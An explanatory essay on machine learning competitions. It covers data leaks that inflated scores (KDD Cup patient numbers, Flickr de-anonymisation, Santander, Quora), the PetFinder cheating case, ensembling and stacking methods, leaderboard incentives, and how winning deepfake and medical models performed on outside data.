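In an interview on Data Skeptic's *Predictive Models on Random Data*, Claudia Perlich describes an attempt at Amazon to predict which customers would buy jewellery. The model predicted that people who had bought nothing in any other category were extremely likely to buy it. The database contained only people who had bought something, so a customer with no other purchases must have bought jewellery. The rule would hold on any test set drawn from that database, but it is useless for finding new customers.

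The effect on scores is easy to calculate. Suppose a model is right on a share $a$ of ordinary examples, and a leak gives away the answer on a share $q$ of all examples. The model's accuracy is then

$$q+(1-q)\,a$$

With $a=0.8$ and $q=0.3$, the model scores the same 86% on the public and private examples, but it will be right at most 80% of the time once the leak is gone. It may do worse, because a model trained with a leak can learn less from the rest of the data.

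DataEval's *Data Leakage* summarises a 2022 taxonomy of leaks by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. In some leaks, the training and test data are not properly separated, and splitting them better can help. In others, the test data do not represent the cases the model is meant for, and no split of the same data will reveal the problem.

### Patient numbers that predicted cancer

A well-documented medical case comes from the 2008 KDD Cup, an annual data mining contest older than Kaggle. Siemens supplied data on 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had breast cancer. Its software had marked suspicious spots on their mammograms and described each spot with 117 unexplained numbers. One task was to rank the spots by how likely they were to be cancerous. The other was to list as many patients as possible who were certainly healthy, and a single patient with cancer on the list disqualified the entry.

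The winning team examined the patients' identification numbers, which modellers normally ignore. The figures in the winners' report, by Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), in *Breast Cancer Identification*, give this pattern:

| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

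The pattern also held in the test data. On the ranking task, adding the number range raised the team's score in its own tests from 0.0834 to 0.0882, or about 6%, though Perlich later recalled a gain of 30%. The effect was much larger on the other task. Without the patient numbers, a model typically listed a patient with cancer as healthy within the first 200 patients, while with them the first such mistake came at around 1,100. The team submitted a list of 1,020 patients and won by a wide margin. A hospital that used this method to decide which patients to send home would have been relying on a pattern that came from how Siemens had assembled the data set.

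The organisers explained that they had combined data from different periods to get more cancer cases. Deleting the patient numbers would not have fixed the problem. Perlich and colleagues tried to predict a patient's number range from the 117 measurements of harmless spots alone, and reached an AUC of 0.865 for the lowest range and 0.75 for the highest. The images themselves carried traces of where the data came from, perhaps because the machines were calibrated differently. Perlich and colleagues concluded that every entrant had probably benefited without knowing it.

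The same team won a second 2008 contest, run by the data mining section of INFORMS, a professional society for operations research. Entrants had to identify the records of patients who had caught pneumonia in hospital. The organisers deleted the pneumonia codes from the records. This left some records that listed no illness but were marked as medical in another column, and every such record in the test data was a pneumonia case.

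Rosset and colleagues estimate that this clue alone gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.83 for the runner-up's entire entry. The winning entry scored 0.88. The winning team had coded the clue as a feature, but its software for building features automatically reached 0.88 without that feature. A modeller could easily have exploited the leak unknowingly through a small technical choice. One model scored 0.80 when it treated the number of illness codes as a quantity, and 0.88 when it treated each count as a separate category, because it could then give "no codes" its own weight.

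### Looking up the answers on Flickr

Kaggle's 2011 social network contest gave entrants 7.2 million links between 1.1 million anonymous accounts. They had to identify the real links among 8,960 others, half of which the organisers had made up. The contest aimed to promote research on link prediction, the problem of guessing who is connected to whom. During the contest, entrants learned on the forum that the data came from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

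One of the 119 teams collected its own copy of part of Flickr's network and matched the anonymous accounts to real ones. As KDnuggets' *Defeating Machine Learning* (2011) relays from Narayanan, a member of the team, the goal was to look up each test pair in the real network. Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein (2011), in *Link Prediction by De-anonymization*, describe how it worked:

1. Take the accounts with the most incoming links in each network. These are largely the same people, so 27 of the top 30 appeared in both lists.
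2. For each pair of these accounts, measure how much their followers overlap. The overlaps are similar in both networks, and by comparing them the team matched ten accounts by eye.
3. Take an unmatched account and compare its already matched neighbours with those of candidates on Flickr. Accept the best candidate if it is similar enough and clearly ahead of the next.
4. Repeat, using each new match to find others.

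In the first round, the team matched about 120,000 accounts in a few hours on an ordinary laptop, and 99.3% of the matches they could check were correct. In the final entry, they settled 57% of the test links by direct look-up, with 98.7% accuracy. Where an account had several possible matches, they accepted an answer only if all of the matches agreed, which settled another 19%. For the rest, they used a conventional model trained on test answers recovered from Flickr.

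The entry won with an AUC of 0.981, against 0.969 for the runner-up, which used link prediction alone. The winners' conventional model scored 0.953 on the full test set, even with some of the test answers in its training data, so the team would have trailed the runner-up without the look-ups.

Once it had a clear lead, the team told the organisers what it was doing and offered to withdraw. The organisers accepted the method and remarked on its novelty. Narayanan and colleagues say they entered to draw attention to this weakness in contests. They warned that a less open team could hide the trick by training an ordinary-looking model on the recovered answers. Someone checking the code might not notice, because winning entries combine many models with a huge number of parameters.

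### Shifted rows at Santander

In 2018 the bank Santander offered $60,000 in prizes for predicting the value of customers' transactions. It disguised the data by replacing the names of rows and columns with codes and shuffling both. The data had 4,459 training rows, 49,342 test rows and almost 5,000 columns, and 96.5% of the entries were zero.

One participant's unusually low error revealed the leak. In *Beating The Best*, a competitor's slides about the contest, Muir (2019) reports that this participant had an error of 0.70 while hundreds of others were only just reaching 1.6 to 1.7. The metric was the root mean squared error of the logarithms, so an error of 0.70 means that a typical prediction is wrong by a factor of about two, while 1.65 means a factor of about five.

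Many rows were the same customer's history at different times. Sorting the rows and columns by how many non-zero values they contained brought related ones together, so that neighbouring rows held the same values shifted sideways. In a simplified example, one row contains 8, 2, 5, with the newest value first, and another contains 4, 7, 8, 2. The second row is the same history two steps later. The target was the value two steps ahead, so the answer for the first row is 4. Competitors could also add test rows, with their recovered answers, to their training data.

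The organisers said they could not disclose the methods or extent of any leakage, and that the host had decided to let the contest continue unchanged. Entrants who wanted to win then had to work on reconstructing the shuffled histories. A bank already has its customers' histories in order, so it does not need to reconstruct them, and it cannot look up a transaction that has not happened yet.

Muir argues from the shape of the data that the values were coded times between a customer's contacts with the bank, not sums of money. This is one competitor's interpretation, but if it is right, thousands of teams were predicting something other than what the contest described.

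### Question counts at Quora

The question-and-answer site Quora asked Kaggle competitors to predict whether two questions meant the same thing. Competitors could compare the wording, but they found that counting how often each question appeared in the data also improved their predictions. The notebook *Question Occurrence Frequencies* joins the training and test pairs into one list, numbers each distinct question and counts its appearances. A question that appeared often was more likely to have duplicates, probably because of how Quora had chosen the pairs.

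InData Labs, which entered the contest, reports that competitors called these "magic" features because they were so strong, and that nobody knew at first whether the features would be useful to Quora. Some text models also picked up the counts by accident, because a common way of weighting words depends on how often the same text recurs.

Other features used the links between questions. If question A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A probably means the same as C. Quora could use that reasoning on its own site, where it also has many labelled pairs. It could not use the counts in the same way, because they depend on which pairs it included in the contest. Both kinds of feature came from the structure of the data and raised scores, so competitors had no reason based on score to distinguish between them.

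### Fraud in the PetFinder contest

PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, ran a Kaggle contest on predicting how quickly animals would find homes. It planned to turn the winning entry into tools for improving pets' profiles. A team called BestPetting won the first prize of $10,000. In 2020 Kaggle disqualified the team for using hidden test answers and concealing their use.

According to Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*, the team had probably collected the answers from Kaggle or from PetFinder.my's website. It encoded them and spread the decoding over many layers of code with dull names such as "get_dict" and "process". The program inserted the true answer for only about one pet in ten to make the result look realistic. Without the true answers, the entry would have scored about 0.43 and placed roughly 100th.

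Vice gives the winning score as 0.912 out of 1, which does not fit the rest of its account. Correcting one answer in ten at random removes about a tenth of the error, which would raise a score of 0.43 to about 0.49. A score near 0.49 is also more consistent with nobody raising concerns for nine months.

Benjamin Minixhofer, an Austrian teenager who had finished sixth, found the fraud after volunteering to help PetFinder.my use the winning code. Kaggle permanently banned one team member, Pavel Pleskov, a top-ranked Grandmaster, saying the evidence pointed to him as the key party. He also lost his job at a software company that advertised its Kaggle Grandmasters. Pleskov apologised, said he would return the prize money and wrote that he had cheated for Kaggle points and the number one ranking, not money.

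### Permitted, useless and fraudulent

Whether an entry breaks the rules, whether its result is useful to the host and whether the entrant deceived anyone are separate questions, though people call all of these cases cheating.

Using the patient numbers broke no rule. Perlich thinks everything in a contest's data is fair game for anyone who can find it, though she believes many rivals considered this cheating. She also says she would have built a different model if Siemens had planned to use it. Rosset and colleagues add that the numbers were illegitimate as predictors because a patient's range seemed to depend on whether she already had cancer. If the ranges had instead corresponded to regions with different cancer rates, a model for those regions could reasonably have used them.

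The organisers also approved the Flickr entry, but it defeated the purpose of the contest, which was to improve link prediction. Perlich considers this closer to cheating than using the patient numbers, because people who re-identify accounts know what they are doing. She is interested instead in leaks that mislead a modeller who is trying to do the job properly.

Using leaked answers is fraud only if it involves deception, however much the competitor gains. The Flickr team looked up about three quarters of the test answers but told the organisers, whereas BestPetting inserted about a tenth of the answers and hid them.

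An entrant can also break a rule without using a leak or deceiving anyone. In 2020 the provisional leaders of Facebook's contest on detecting deepfakes, which are faked videos of people, were disqualified. Synced (2020) reports that the team, called All Faces Are Real, had added faces from YouTube videos whose licence allowed commercial use. The rules permitted outside data only if it was free to all participants and the team announced it on the forum before the entry deadline. The team disputed the decision. Extra faces may well make a detector better at spotting deepfakes, so this breach may have served the host's purpose better than the permitted use of leaks at Santander did.

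All of these entries are scored the same way, so only people who read the code, write the rules or ask the winners what they did can tell them apart.

### How common leaks are

Nobody knows what share of Kaggle contests have had leaks. *Handling leakage*, part of Banachewicz and Massaron's Packt book, calls them a common issue that can affect the outcome, and competitors call them "golden features". *Target Leakage in Machine Learning* (Guts, 2018) lists two further Kaggle examples. One is a 2011 contest on participation in Wikipedia, where removing user identities did not make the data anonymous. The other is Truly Native, a 2015 contest on spotting sponsored web pages, where the dates in the file archives revealed information about the answers, according to the course transcript *Leaderboard probing and examples of rare data leaks*. Rosset and colleagues name two earlier KDD Cups with leaks,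 in 2000 and 2007, besides the two contests they won in 2008.

Studies of leakage outside contests mostly count mistakes in the modeller's own procedure. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) used automatic code analysis and found that such mistakes were common across different types of public notebooks. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured their effects on 2,047 data sets and found that selection leakage, which includes choosing a model by its test score, had the largest effects. Neither result shows how often contest hosts release flawed data.

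The known cases are the ones that somebody disclosed, and they are unlikely to be typical. Santander's leak became known because one score was implausibly good. The winners of the breast cancer and Flickr contests were researchers who published what they had done. Other competitors may use a leak for a small gain and not mention it, or not realize that their model has picked one up, and neither case would come to light in these ways.

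Leaks can also come from the platform. A fault in Kaggle's API exposed private leaderboard data while contests were running. Kaggle was still working out which competitions the fault had affected when Security Report published *Kaggle fixes vulnerability that disclosed private leaderboard data via API*.

### Do open forums solve the problem?

Defenders of contests can reply that leaks come out quickly because thousands of competitors examine the same data and discuss it in public, and that a leak everyone knows about gives no one an advantage. This is partly true. Few company projects have hundreds of outsiders searching the data for anything odd, and the Quora counts became widely known enough to get a nickname.

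Leaks often come to light late in a contest, however. On Zindi, another contest site, a competitor raised a leak in a flood-mapping contest four days before it closed, after almost three months of work. *What is Zindi's general policy regarding leak?* (2025), the resulting discussion, also shows how hard it is to tell who has benefited. The competitor first accused the top ten teams of knowingly using the leak, then apologised. The competitor later proposed applying the leak to a model's predictions, reasoning that if the score did not improve, the model had already learned the leak.

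The reward also discourages early disclosure. A competitor who finds a leak in the first week can use it alone until the deadline or give it to every rival. Once a leak is public, everyone has to use it to keep up, so disclosure does not restore the original contest. *Downside of random split* (2022) complains that competitors in another Zindi contest, on classifying payments, had to spend time exploiting a leak as well as modelling. The host had split each user's transactions at random, so competitors could sort them by time and find clues in neighbouring transactions.

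Another defence is that finding a leak teaches the host something about the data. Perlich argues that her team could prove the data were flawed, and that nobody should use the model in practice, only because it was bold enough to include the patient numbers. That proof was worth more to Siemens than another small gain in the ranking score. Rosset and colleagues likewise treat the search for leaks as an essential part of data analysis and believe that many real projects fail because of leaks nobody noticed.

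But the host learns this only if the finder explains the leak, and competitors can raise their scores by using a leak without explaining it. Muir complains that Santander's winner had code but no explanation. The host also usually learns this after spending the prize money on predictions it cannot use. Rosset and colleagues recommend trying a model early in conditions as close as possible to its real use. Minixhofer found the PetFinder fraud while doing that kind of work as a volunteer, nine months late. A host that never tries to use the winning code cannot discover problems this way.

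## What do winning solutions consist of?

Competitors who find no leak to exploit have to win by modelling, often with an ensemble, which is a predictor that combines several models. In contests on tables of data, many winners have combined the predictions of dozens of models. In contests on sound, images and text, winners usually adapt several versions of a neural network that someone else has trained and combine them.

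### Thirty-three models for nine product categories

In 2015 the Otto Group, a German retailer, asked Kaggle competitors to sort products into nine categories. Competitors had 93 numbers for each product, with no explanation of what the numbers measured. There were 61,879 labelled products and 144,369 in the test set. *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020), a study of how leaderboards affect contests, reports that 2,734 teams made 34,300 submissions in two months.

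Gilberto Titericz and Stanislav Semenov won with a three-layer entry. The first layer had 33 models, including neural networks and nearest-neighbour methods, which classify a product by the categories of the most similar labelled products. The second layer had three models, which took as input the first layer's predictions and a few extra features, such as a product's distance from the nearest products in each category. The third layer was a weighted average of those three models' predictions.

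One of the three second-layer models used XGBoost, a program for gradient boosting that became a standard tool on Kaggle. Gradient boosting builds a predictor out of many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about the features. It starts with a crude guess, such as the average answer, and fits a tree to the errors. It then adds a fraction of that tree's output to the guess and repeats the process with the errors that remain. After $m$ trees the prediction for an example $x$ is

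$$F_m(x)=F_{m-1}(x)+\nu\,h_m(x)$$

where $h_m$ is the newest tree and $\nu$ is the fraction, often 0.1 or less. A gradient-boosted model is therefore already an ensemble, and Titericz and Semenov built an ensemble of ensembles.

### Stacking, step by step

Competitors call it stacking when they feed the predictions of some models into another model. The difficulty is that most models do much better on the examples they were trained on than on new ones. A method that copies the single nearest labelled product gets every training product right, because each product is its own nearest neighbour. A second-layer model trained on those predictions would trust the method completely and then fail on the test set. Competitors avoid this as follows:

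1. Run cross-validation on a first-layer model and keep the prediction for each example from the round that held it back. These are called out-of-fold predictions.
2. Do the same for every other first-layer model, dividing the data in the same way.
3. Put the out-of-fold predictions side by side in a new table and train a second-layer model to predict the true answers from them.
4. Run the first-layer models on the test set and give their predictions to the second-layer model.

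The second-layer model can learn to rely on different models for different kinds of example, rather than using one set of weights for all of them.

### Seventy-five models for podcast listening

The same design won ten years later, in an April 2025 contest to predict how many minutes people would listen to a podcast episode. The contest was one of Kaggle's Playground contests, which are mainly for practice. Deotte's *Grandmaster Pro Tip* describes the winning entry, a three-layer stack with 75 first-layer models chosen from 500 experiments. The article is on the website of the chip maker NVIDIA and recommends the company's software, so its emphasis on training hundreds of models quickly is partly advertising.

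Competitors had noticed that listening time was roughly 0.72 times the length of the episode. This suggested four ways to set up the problem:

- Predict the listening time directly.
- Predict the share of the episode that people hear, then multiply by its length.
- Fit a straight-line model first, then predict how far the true time is from the line.
- Predict the episode's length where it is missing, as it was in 12% of rows, and use the result in any of the other models.

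These models tend to make different mistakes. If a model predicts the share of an episode heard, an error of 0.05 is three minutes for a one-hour episode and six for a two-hour one. The error of a model that predicts minutes directly doesn't necessarily grow with length in the same way.

Deotte chose among the 500 models by forward selection, which adds models to the stack for as long as they improve the cross-validation score. The second layer can also take features computed from the first layer's predictions, such as their average and how much they disagree. Deotte recommends using a weighted average of gradient-boosted trees and a neural network in the second layer. With five-part cross-validation, 500 experiments would require 2,500 training runs before the stack itself is trained.

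The finished stack had a root mean squared error of 11.54 minutes in cross-validation and 11.44 minutes on the private test data. Choosing 75 of 500 models by their scores could have made the cross-validation error too low, but the error on the private data was slightly lower.

Deotte gives no score for the best single model, so readers cannot tell how much of the result came from stacking, the four set-ups or anything else. Forward selection produces some of this information, because the competitor has to measure how much each new model helps. However, competitors gain nothing on the private leaderboard by publishing those numbers.

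### Why combining models works

Suppose $M$ models make errors that average zero and have variance $\sigma^2$, and any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error contains $M$ terms of size $\sigma^2$, one for each model, and $M(M-1)$ terms of size $\rho\sigma^2$, one for each ordered pair. Dividing the sum by $M^2$ gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average})=\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{M}$$

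Adding models shrinks only the second term. With $\sigma^2=1$ and ten models, the variance is 0.91 if the correlation is 0.9 and 0.64 if it is 0.6. The typical error (the square root of the variance) is therefore about 5% lower than a single model's in the first case and 20% lower in the second. At a correlation of 0.9, going from ten models to 75 lowers the variance only to 0.901. A competitor with ten similar models therefore gains much more from finding a different kind of model than from training 65 more of the same kind.

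Some of the correlation between models' errors is unavoidable. If a listener stops an episode because the phone rings, every model will overestimate that listening time, and no ensemble can correct the error. The similarity that Mania and colleagues found between models on ImageNet helps protect a test set from overfitting, but it also limits how much an ensemble can improve predictions.

Ensembles can also benefit from models that nobody would use alone. If the better of two models has errors with standard deviation $\sigma_1$ and the worse has $\sigma_2$, the best weighted average includes some of the worse model whenever

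$$\rho<\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}$$

Combining a model with one whose errors are typically 10% larger can improve on the better model alone if the correlation between their errors is below 0.91. At a correlation of 0.6, the best mixture gives the worse model 38% of the weight and has a typical error 6.7% below that of the better model. This is why a winning stack can include crude methods alongside strong ones.

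Many competitors find the weights by hill climbing, which NVIDIA also recommends in a guide to its Grandmasters' methods. Usually, the competitor starts with the best single model, tries adding each of the others at various weights, keeps the addition that most improves the validation score, and repeats until no addition raises the score. The search reuses the same validation answers, so it can overfit them, as repeated submissions can overfit a public leaderboard.

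### Training on guessed answers

Pseudo-labelling lets competitors train on unlabelled data. They train a model on the labelled data, use it to predict labels for the unlabelled examples, and then train a second model on both sets, treating the predictions as true labels. Deotte took the extra examples from the test set.

The second model learns what the data look like from the unlabelled examples, though the guessed answers contain no new facts about the true ones. The guesses help most when the first model is usually right, because the second model also learns the first model's mistakes. Many competitors keep only the first model's high-confidence predictions.

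Pseudo-labels can also spoil cross-validation. If the first model was trained on all the labelled data, its guesses are influenced by every true answer, including those in the part held back for validation. A second model trained on those guesses will look better than it is. To prevent this, the competitor has to make a separate set of pseudo-labels for each training-validation split, using only the data available for training in that split.

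Deotte notes that the technique is useful outside contests when extra unlabelled data is available. It often is, since a hospital, for example, may have many more scans than diagnoses. But a company that needs a prediction for each new podcast episode as it appears cannot train on next month's episodes, whereas a Kaggle competitor can often download the whole test set on the first day.

Pseudo-labels were also important in BirdCLEF 2025, a contest on identifying species from sound recordings. Benhamou, in *BirdCLEF 2025 solutions review*, compared the top three entries and found that they had converged on much the same recipe:

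- Convolutional networks, which look for local patterns, together with models that detect when a sound occurs in a recording.
- Pseudo-labelling, or repeated rounds of it, known as self-training.
- Recordings from outside the contest.
- Heavy augmentation, meaning artificial changes to the training recordings that make the model less sensitive to such changes.
- Ensembling and smoothing of the predictions over time.

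Benhamou thinks the winner probably came out ahead because it used stronger self-training on longer stretches of audio and worked more carefully to keep predictions steady from one moment to the next. This is partly inference, because some of the teams' accounts were only partially accessible. Comparing three finished entries also cannot isolate the effect of one component, whereas training the same system with and without that component would.

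### How typical are these recipes?

Gradient boosting is also common among winners on other contest sites. DrivenData, one such site, reports that all the winning teams in a contest on forecasting water supply used gradient-boosted trees, except the team that came second.

Pseudo-labels and the choice of network are prominent in contests on text. *Secret Ingredients Found in Kaggle Competitions from 2021 to 2023* describes Liliana Badillo and Salomon Marquez's analysis of 27 accounts by top-three teams in nine contests. They identified four widely used elements that had improved winners' private scores, including model architectures and pseudo-labels. *Secret Ingredients* also describes a review of the top ten accounts from 11 medical imaging contests, which shows a shift from convolutional networks to vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a series of patches.

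These surveys show what winners have in common, but not what made them win. If all 27 teams used pseudo-labels, the teams in 200th place may have used them too. Finding out would require the same information about losing entries, which teams have less reason to write up. Winners also choose which parts of their work to describe, and may credit whatever they enjoyed or found last.

### How the ranking shapes effort

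Stacks like these take a lot of work for small gains in score. Lemus and Marshall's study of 57 Kaggle contests, held between 2010 and 2016 with an average prize of about $30,000, helps explain why strong teams keep going. The top-scoring quarter of teams averaged 40 submissions each, compared with 16.5 for all teams. About a fifth of submissions came in the last tenth of the contest.

Soon after somebody raised the best public score by a clear margin, teams that went on to finish in the top ten made about 5% more submissions than before, and the other teams made about 4% fewer.

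All 57 contests had a public leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall built a model to estimate what would have happened without one. In the model, a team that has just finished a submission finds out what effort the next one would cost, $c$, and continues if

$$c\le V_{\text{continue}}-V_{\text{stop}}$$

where the two values are the prize money it can expect if it continues and if it stops. With a leaderboard, these values depend on the rivals' current scores. Without one, the team knows only its own scores and has to guess what it is up against. Lemus and Marshall estimated costs and abilities from the real submissions, then simulated each contest both ways.

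On average, the leaderboard increased the number of submissions by about 21% and the best score by 1.7%. Strong teams made most of the extra submissions. Lemus and Marshall also conclude that weak teams quit earlier, though that estimate is not statistically significant. In about a fifth of the contests, the best score was lower with a leaderboard, because seeing the leaders' scores can discourage people who might have caught up.

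Lemus and Marshall then ran an experiment in which they randomly assigned 220 students to 44 Kaggle contests, with five students in each. The contests lasted ten days, and the best entry in each won a $50 gift card. Half of the contests had a leaderboard. These drew about 39 submissions each, compared with about eight in the rest, and their best scores were higher. But the students without a leaderboard received no feedback, so some of the difference may come from seeing one's own score rather than from competing with others.

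Lemus and Marshall estimate that in most of the 57 real contests, the submissions cost more in total than the prize was worth. Their cost estimates are probably too high, because they multiply the number of submissions by the average cost in their model, which includes the very high costs at which a team would quit instead of submitting. Their broader point about wasted effort is still plausible, since hundreds of teams work on the same problem and only a few get paid.

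The study does not record what the late submissions contained. But stacking suits the last weeks of a contest, because a team that has saved its earlier models' predictions can combine them in new ways without a new idea about the data. Two teams can also merge and average their predictions, which helps most if they worked separately and made different mistakes.

Sponsors could reward things other than the final ranking while a contest is running. *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2025) points out that they base the whole prize on that ranking and so miss the chance to influence effort during the contest.

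### Do shared notebooks make solutions alike?

*To Share, or Not to Share*, Tausczik and Wang's study of code sharing on Kaggle, reports that more than half of the contests on online platforms allow people to share ideas while the contest is running. A good public notebook saves everyone else the work of building a first model, but it may also lead them all to try the same approach. According to *Winning by Learning*, another study of contests, shared knowledge can make it easier to take part, but it can also interrupt people's own search for solutions.

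Hou, Chen and Gu (2021), in *Does exposure to shared solutions lead to better outcomes*, followed Kaggle teams over time and found that shared solutions gave new teams a head start and helped existing teams improve. Less skilled teams benefited more. Sharing had drawbacks as well as benefits for the host, who mainly wants the single best entry and gains little when poor entries become decent.

This does not directly measure whether the models became more alike. The Trojan horse contest is a clear example of convergence, since many of the teams that beat the baseline were reusing one notebook, but it is only one contest.

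Bönisch and Losaria, by contrast, found that the variety of software packages used in Kaggle's public notebooks increased year by year. Competitors also took up new tools quickly, and some of those tools came to dominate winners' accounts of their solutions. The choice of programming language narrowed over the same period, and about 95% of the notebooks are now in Python.

Teams can use a growing variety of packages and still rely on a narrow set of methods. For example, a team can start from a different neural network every year and still follow the same routine of pseudo-labelling and stacking. To settle whether the methods are narrow, researchers would need to know how often different teams' entries make the same mistakes, and Kaggle's public records do not include the predictions.

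### Is heavy ensembling a fault?

Some winning entries don't use a large stack. Deotte reports that the winning entry in the February 2025 Playground contest predicted the target directly, using newly constructed features. NVIDIA's guide puts fast experiments and careful validation first, ahead of stacking. It also recommends checking whether the training and test data differ and whether the target changes over time, to avoid models that look good in validation but fail in use.

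Even the podcast stack depended on understanding the data. Its variety came partly from noticing that listening time follows episode length, a pattern any podcast company could use in a much simpler model. Error analysis, which means examining the examples a model gets wrong, can also show what kind of model an ensemble is missing. The number of models in a winning entry is therefore a poor measure of how much thought went into it.

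Heavy ensembling is also reasonable given what competitions reward. In the podcast contest, reducing the error by 0.01 minutes means predicting listening time 0.6 seconds more accurately. No listener or advertiser would notice that improvement, but it can decide who wins on a crowded leaderboard. Unless the host limits computing time or offers a separate efficiency prize, the scoring doesn't penalize a competitor for using 75 models instead of one.

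A host company that used the podcast stack would have to run 75 models and a second layer for each prediction, and repeat much of the training when listeners' habits changed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much better the stack scores than its best single model, a figure missing from Deotte's account.

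## Did competitions produce results and knowledge that others could use?

An ensemble that needs a lot of computing power can still be worth running if its predictions stay accurate outside the contest. Researchers have tested several winning models on new data, mostly in medicine. The medical models kept much of their accuracy but lost enough to change how a hospital could use them, and deepfake detectors lost far more. In the best-documented case of a company using contest results, Netflix adopted two of the 107 models in a prize-winning entry. Methods have spread more widely than finished models, although the best-known methods existed before the contests that made them popular.

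### Do winning models work on data from elsewhere?

Kaggle hosts usually draw the training and test data from the same source, so a model can score well by using patterns specific to that source. Those patterns may be missing at another hospital or on another website.

Facebook, now Meta, departed from the usual arrangement in its $1 million contest on detecting deepfakes. According to Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020), in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, competitors trained on about 119,000 ten-second clips of paid actors, 100,000 of which had swapped faces. The public score used 4,000 clips of other actors, made in much the same way. The private score used 10,000 clips, half of them similar and half taken from the internet. Competitors submitted code, so they never saw either test set. The private log losses of the five winners were:

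| Team | All private clips | Contest-style clips | Internet videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 0.428 | 0.198 | 0.661 |
| WM | 0.428 | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| NTechLab | 0.435 | 0.170 | 0.704 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 0.435 | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| The Medics | 0.437 | 0.216 | 0.662 |

Lower scores are better, and answering 0.5 for every video would score 0.69. All five detectors did well on the contest-style clips but were at best slightly better than guessing on the internet videos. NTechLab had the best score on the contest-style clips but did slightly worse than guessing on the internet videos. Seferbekov ranked fourth of the five on the contest-style clips but won by doing best on the internet videos.

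The detectors' failure was less complete than their log loss suggests. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that an overconfident detector can score no better than guessing even if it rates most fakes as more suspicious than most genuine videos. The best AUC on the internet videos was 0.734, which means that detector rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine video 73% of the time.

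Seferbekov's detector is still far from accurate enough for a website. Dolhansky and colleagues suggest that fewer than one video in a million may be a deepfake. At a very cautious setting, the detector caught a tenth of the fakes among the internet videos, and 98% of the videos it flagged were fakes. If half of the internet videos were fakes, it flagged about 0.2% of the genuine ones. At those rates, among a million genuine videos and one fake, it would wrongly flag about 2,000 videos and have a one in ten chance of catching the fake.

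Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that the best entry on the public data had an accuracy of 82.56%, while the overall winner had an accuracy of 65.18% on the private data. The five winners had ranked 4th, 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public leaderboard. Meta called deepfake detection an unsolved problem. Dolhansky and colleagues agree but also argue that training on the contest data helps with real deepfakes, because entries that did better on the contest-style clips tended to do better on the internet videos too. The scores fit both views, since the contest separated good detectors from bad ones but its public scores greatly overstated how well the good ones would work.

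The deepfake detection competition could not reliably rank its top entries. According to *Assessment Framework for Deepfake Detection in Real-world Situations* (2023), the top five scores were so close that removing a few fakes or blurring the videos slightly more could have changed the order.

### Prostate biopsies from other laboratories

The results of PANDA, a 2020 Kaggle contest on grading prostate cancer, held up much better. Pathologists grade a biopsy by how abnormal the tissue looks, and competitors had to predict a grade from 0 (no cancer) to 5 (the most aggressive kind). *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer* (Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) reports that 1,010 teams took part, using 10,616 biopsies from one Dutch and one Swedish centre. The organisers then chose 15 of the leading teams, reran their programs on two separate computing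 systems and tested them on biopsies that other laboratories had prepared and scanned.

The score was quadratically weighted kappa, which measures agreement between two sets of grades:

$$\kappa=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of biopsies that the program graded $i$ and the experts graded $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the two sets of grades were unrelated. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The 15 programs averaged 0.931 on the contest's private data, 0.862 on 741 American cases and 0.868 on 330 other European cases.

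Kappa obscures the most important change, which was a rise in false cancer diagnoses. A program chosen as typical of the 15 still found 98.6% of the cancers in the American data. But it correctly cleared only 75.2% of the benign biopsies, compared with 92.9% in the contest, so it reported cancer in about 63 of the 254 American biopsies that had none. Most of these errors gave a benign biopsy a grade of 1. Kappa gives this error its smallest penalty, the same as for confusing grades 3 and 4, even though it turns a benign result into a cancer diagnosis. Competitors therefore had little reason to guard against it in particular.

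On 237 of the American cases, the programs agreed with the specialists about as well as 20 general pathologists did (0.828 against 0.820). The programs missed 1.9% of the cancers, compared with 7.3% for the pathologists, but raised many more false alarms. Bulten and colleagues attribute the false alarms partly to differences between the laboratories' data and partly to cutoffs that the teams chose using only the contest's data. A hospital could choose a new cutoff from a sample of its own biopsies, though the program would then miss more cancers.

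The American result is stronger evidence than the European one. A panel of six American and Canadian specialists graded the American cases, while a single specialist graded the European cases and had also graded the Swedish part of the training data. A program that had learned this specialist's grading habits would have had an advantage on the European test but not on the American one.

### Broken necks and lung tumours

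In 2022 the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) ran a Kaggle contest on finding neck fractures in CT scans. In *Assessing the Performance of Models from the 2022 RSNA Cervical Spine Fracture*, Hu, Patel and Ball (2024) tested seven of the eight winning models on all 1,828 suitable emergency scans that a Toronto trauma hospital had taken in a year. They left out the second-place model because they could not reproduce its contest score from the published code.

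Many of the Toronto scans were of patients who had received a contrast agent, a dye that makes blood vessels visible. The contest data had excluded such scans. *SpineMAE*, a paper on a newer fracture detector, also gives results from Harper and colleagues, who tested one leading contest model on 100 scans from a hospital that had supplied no contest data. The table compares these studies with PANDA. Sensitivity is the share of scans or biopsies from ill or injured patients that a model flags, and specificity is the share of all other scans or biopsies that it clears.

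| Outside data | Sensitivity, contest | Sensitivity, outside | Specificity, contest | Specificity, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PANDA, United States | 99.7% | 98.6% | 92.9% | 75.2% |
| PANDA, Europe | 99.7% | 97.7% | 92.9% | 84.3% |
| Neck fractures, Toronto, no contrast | 87.2% | 67.0% | 94.3% | 92.9% |
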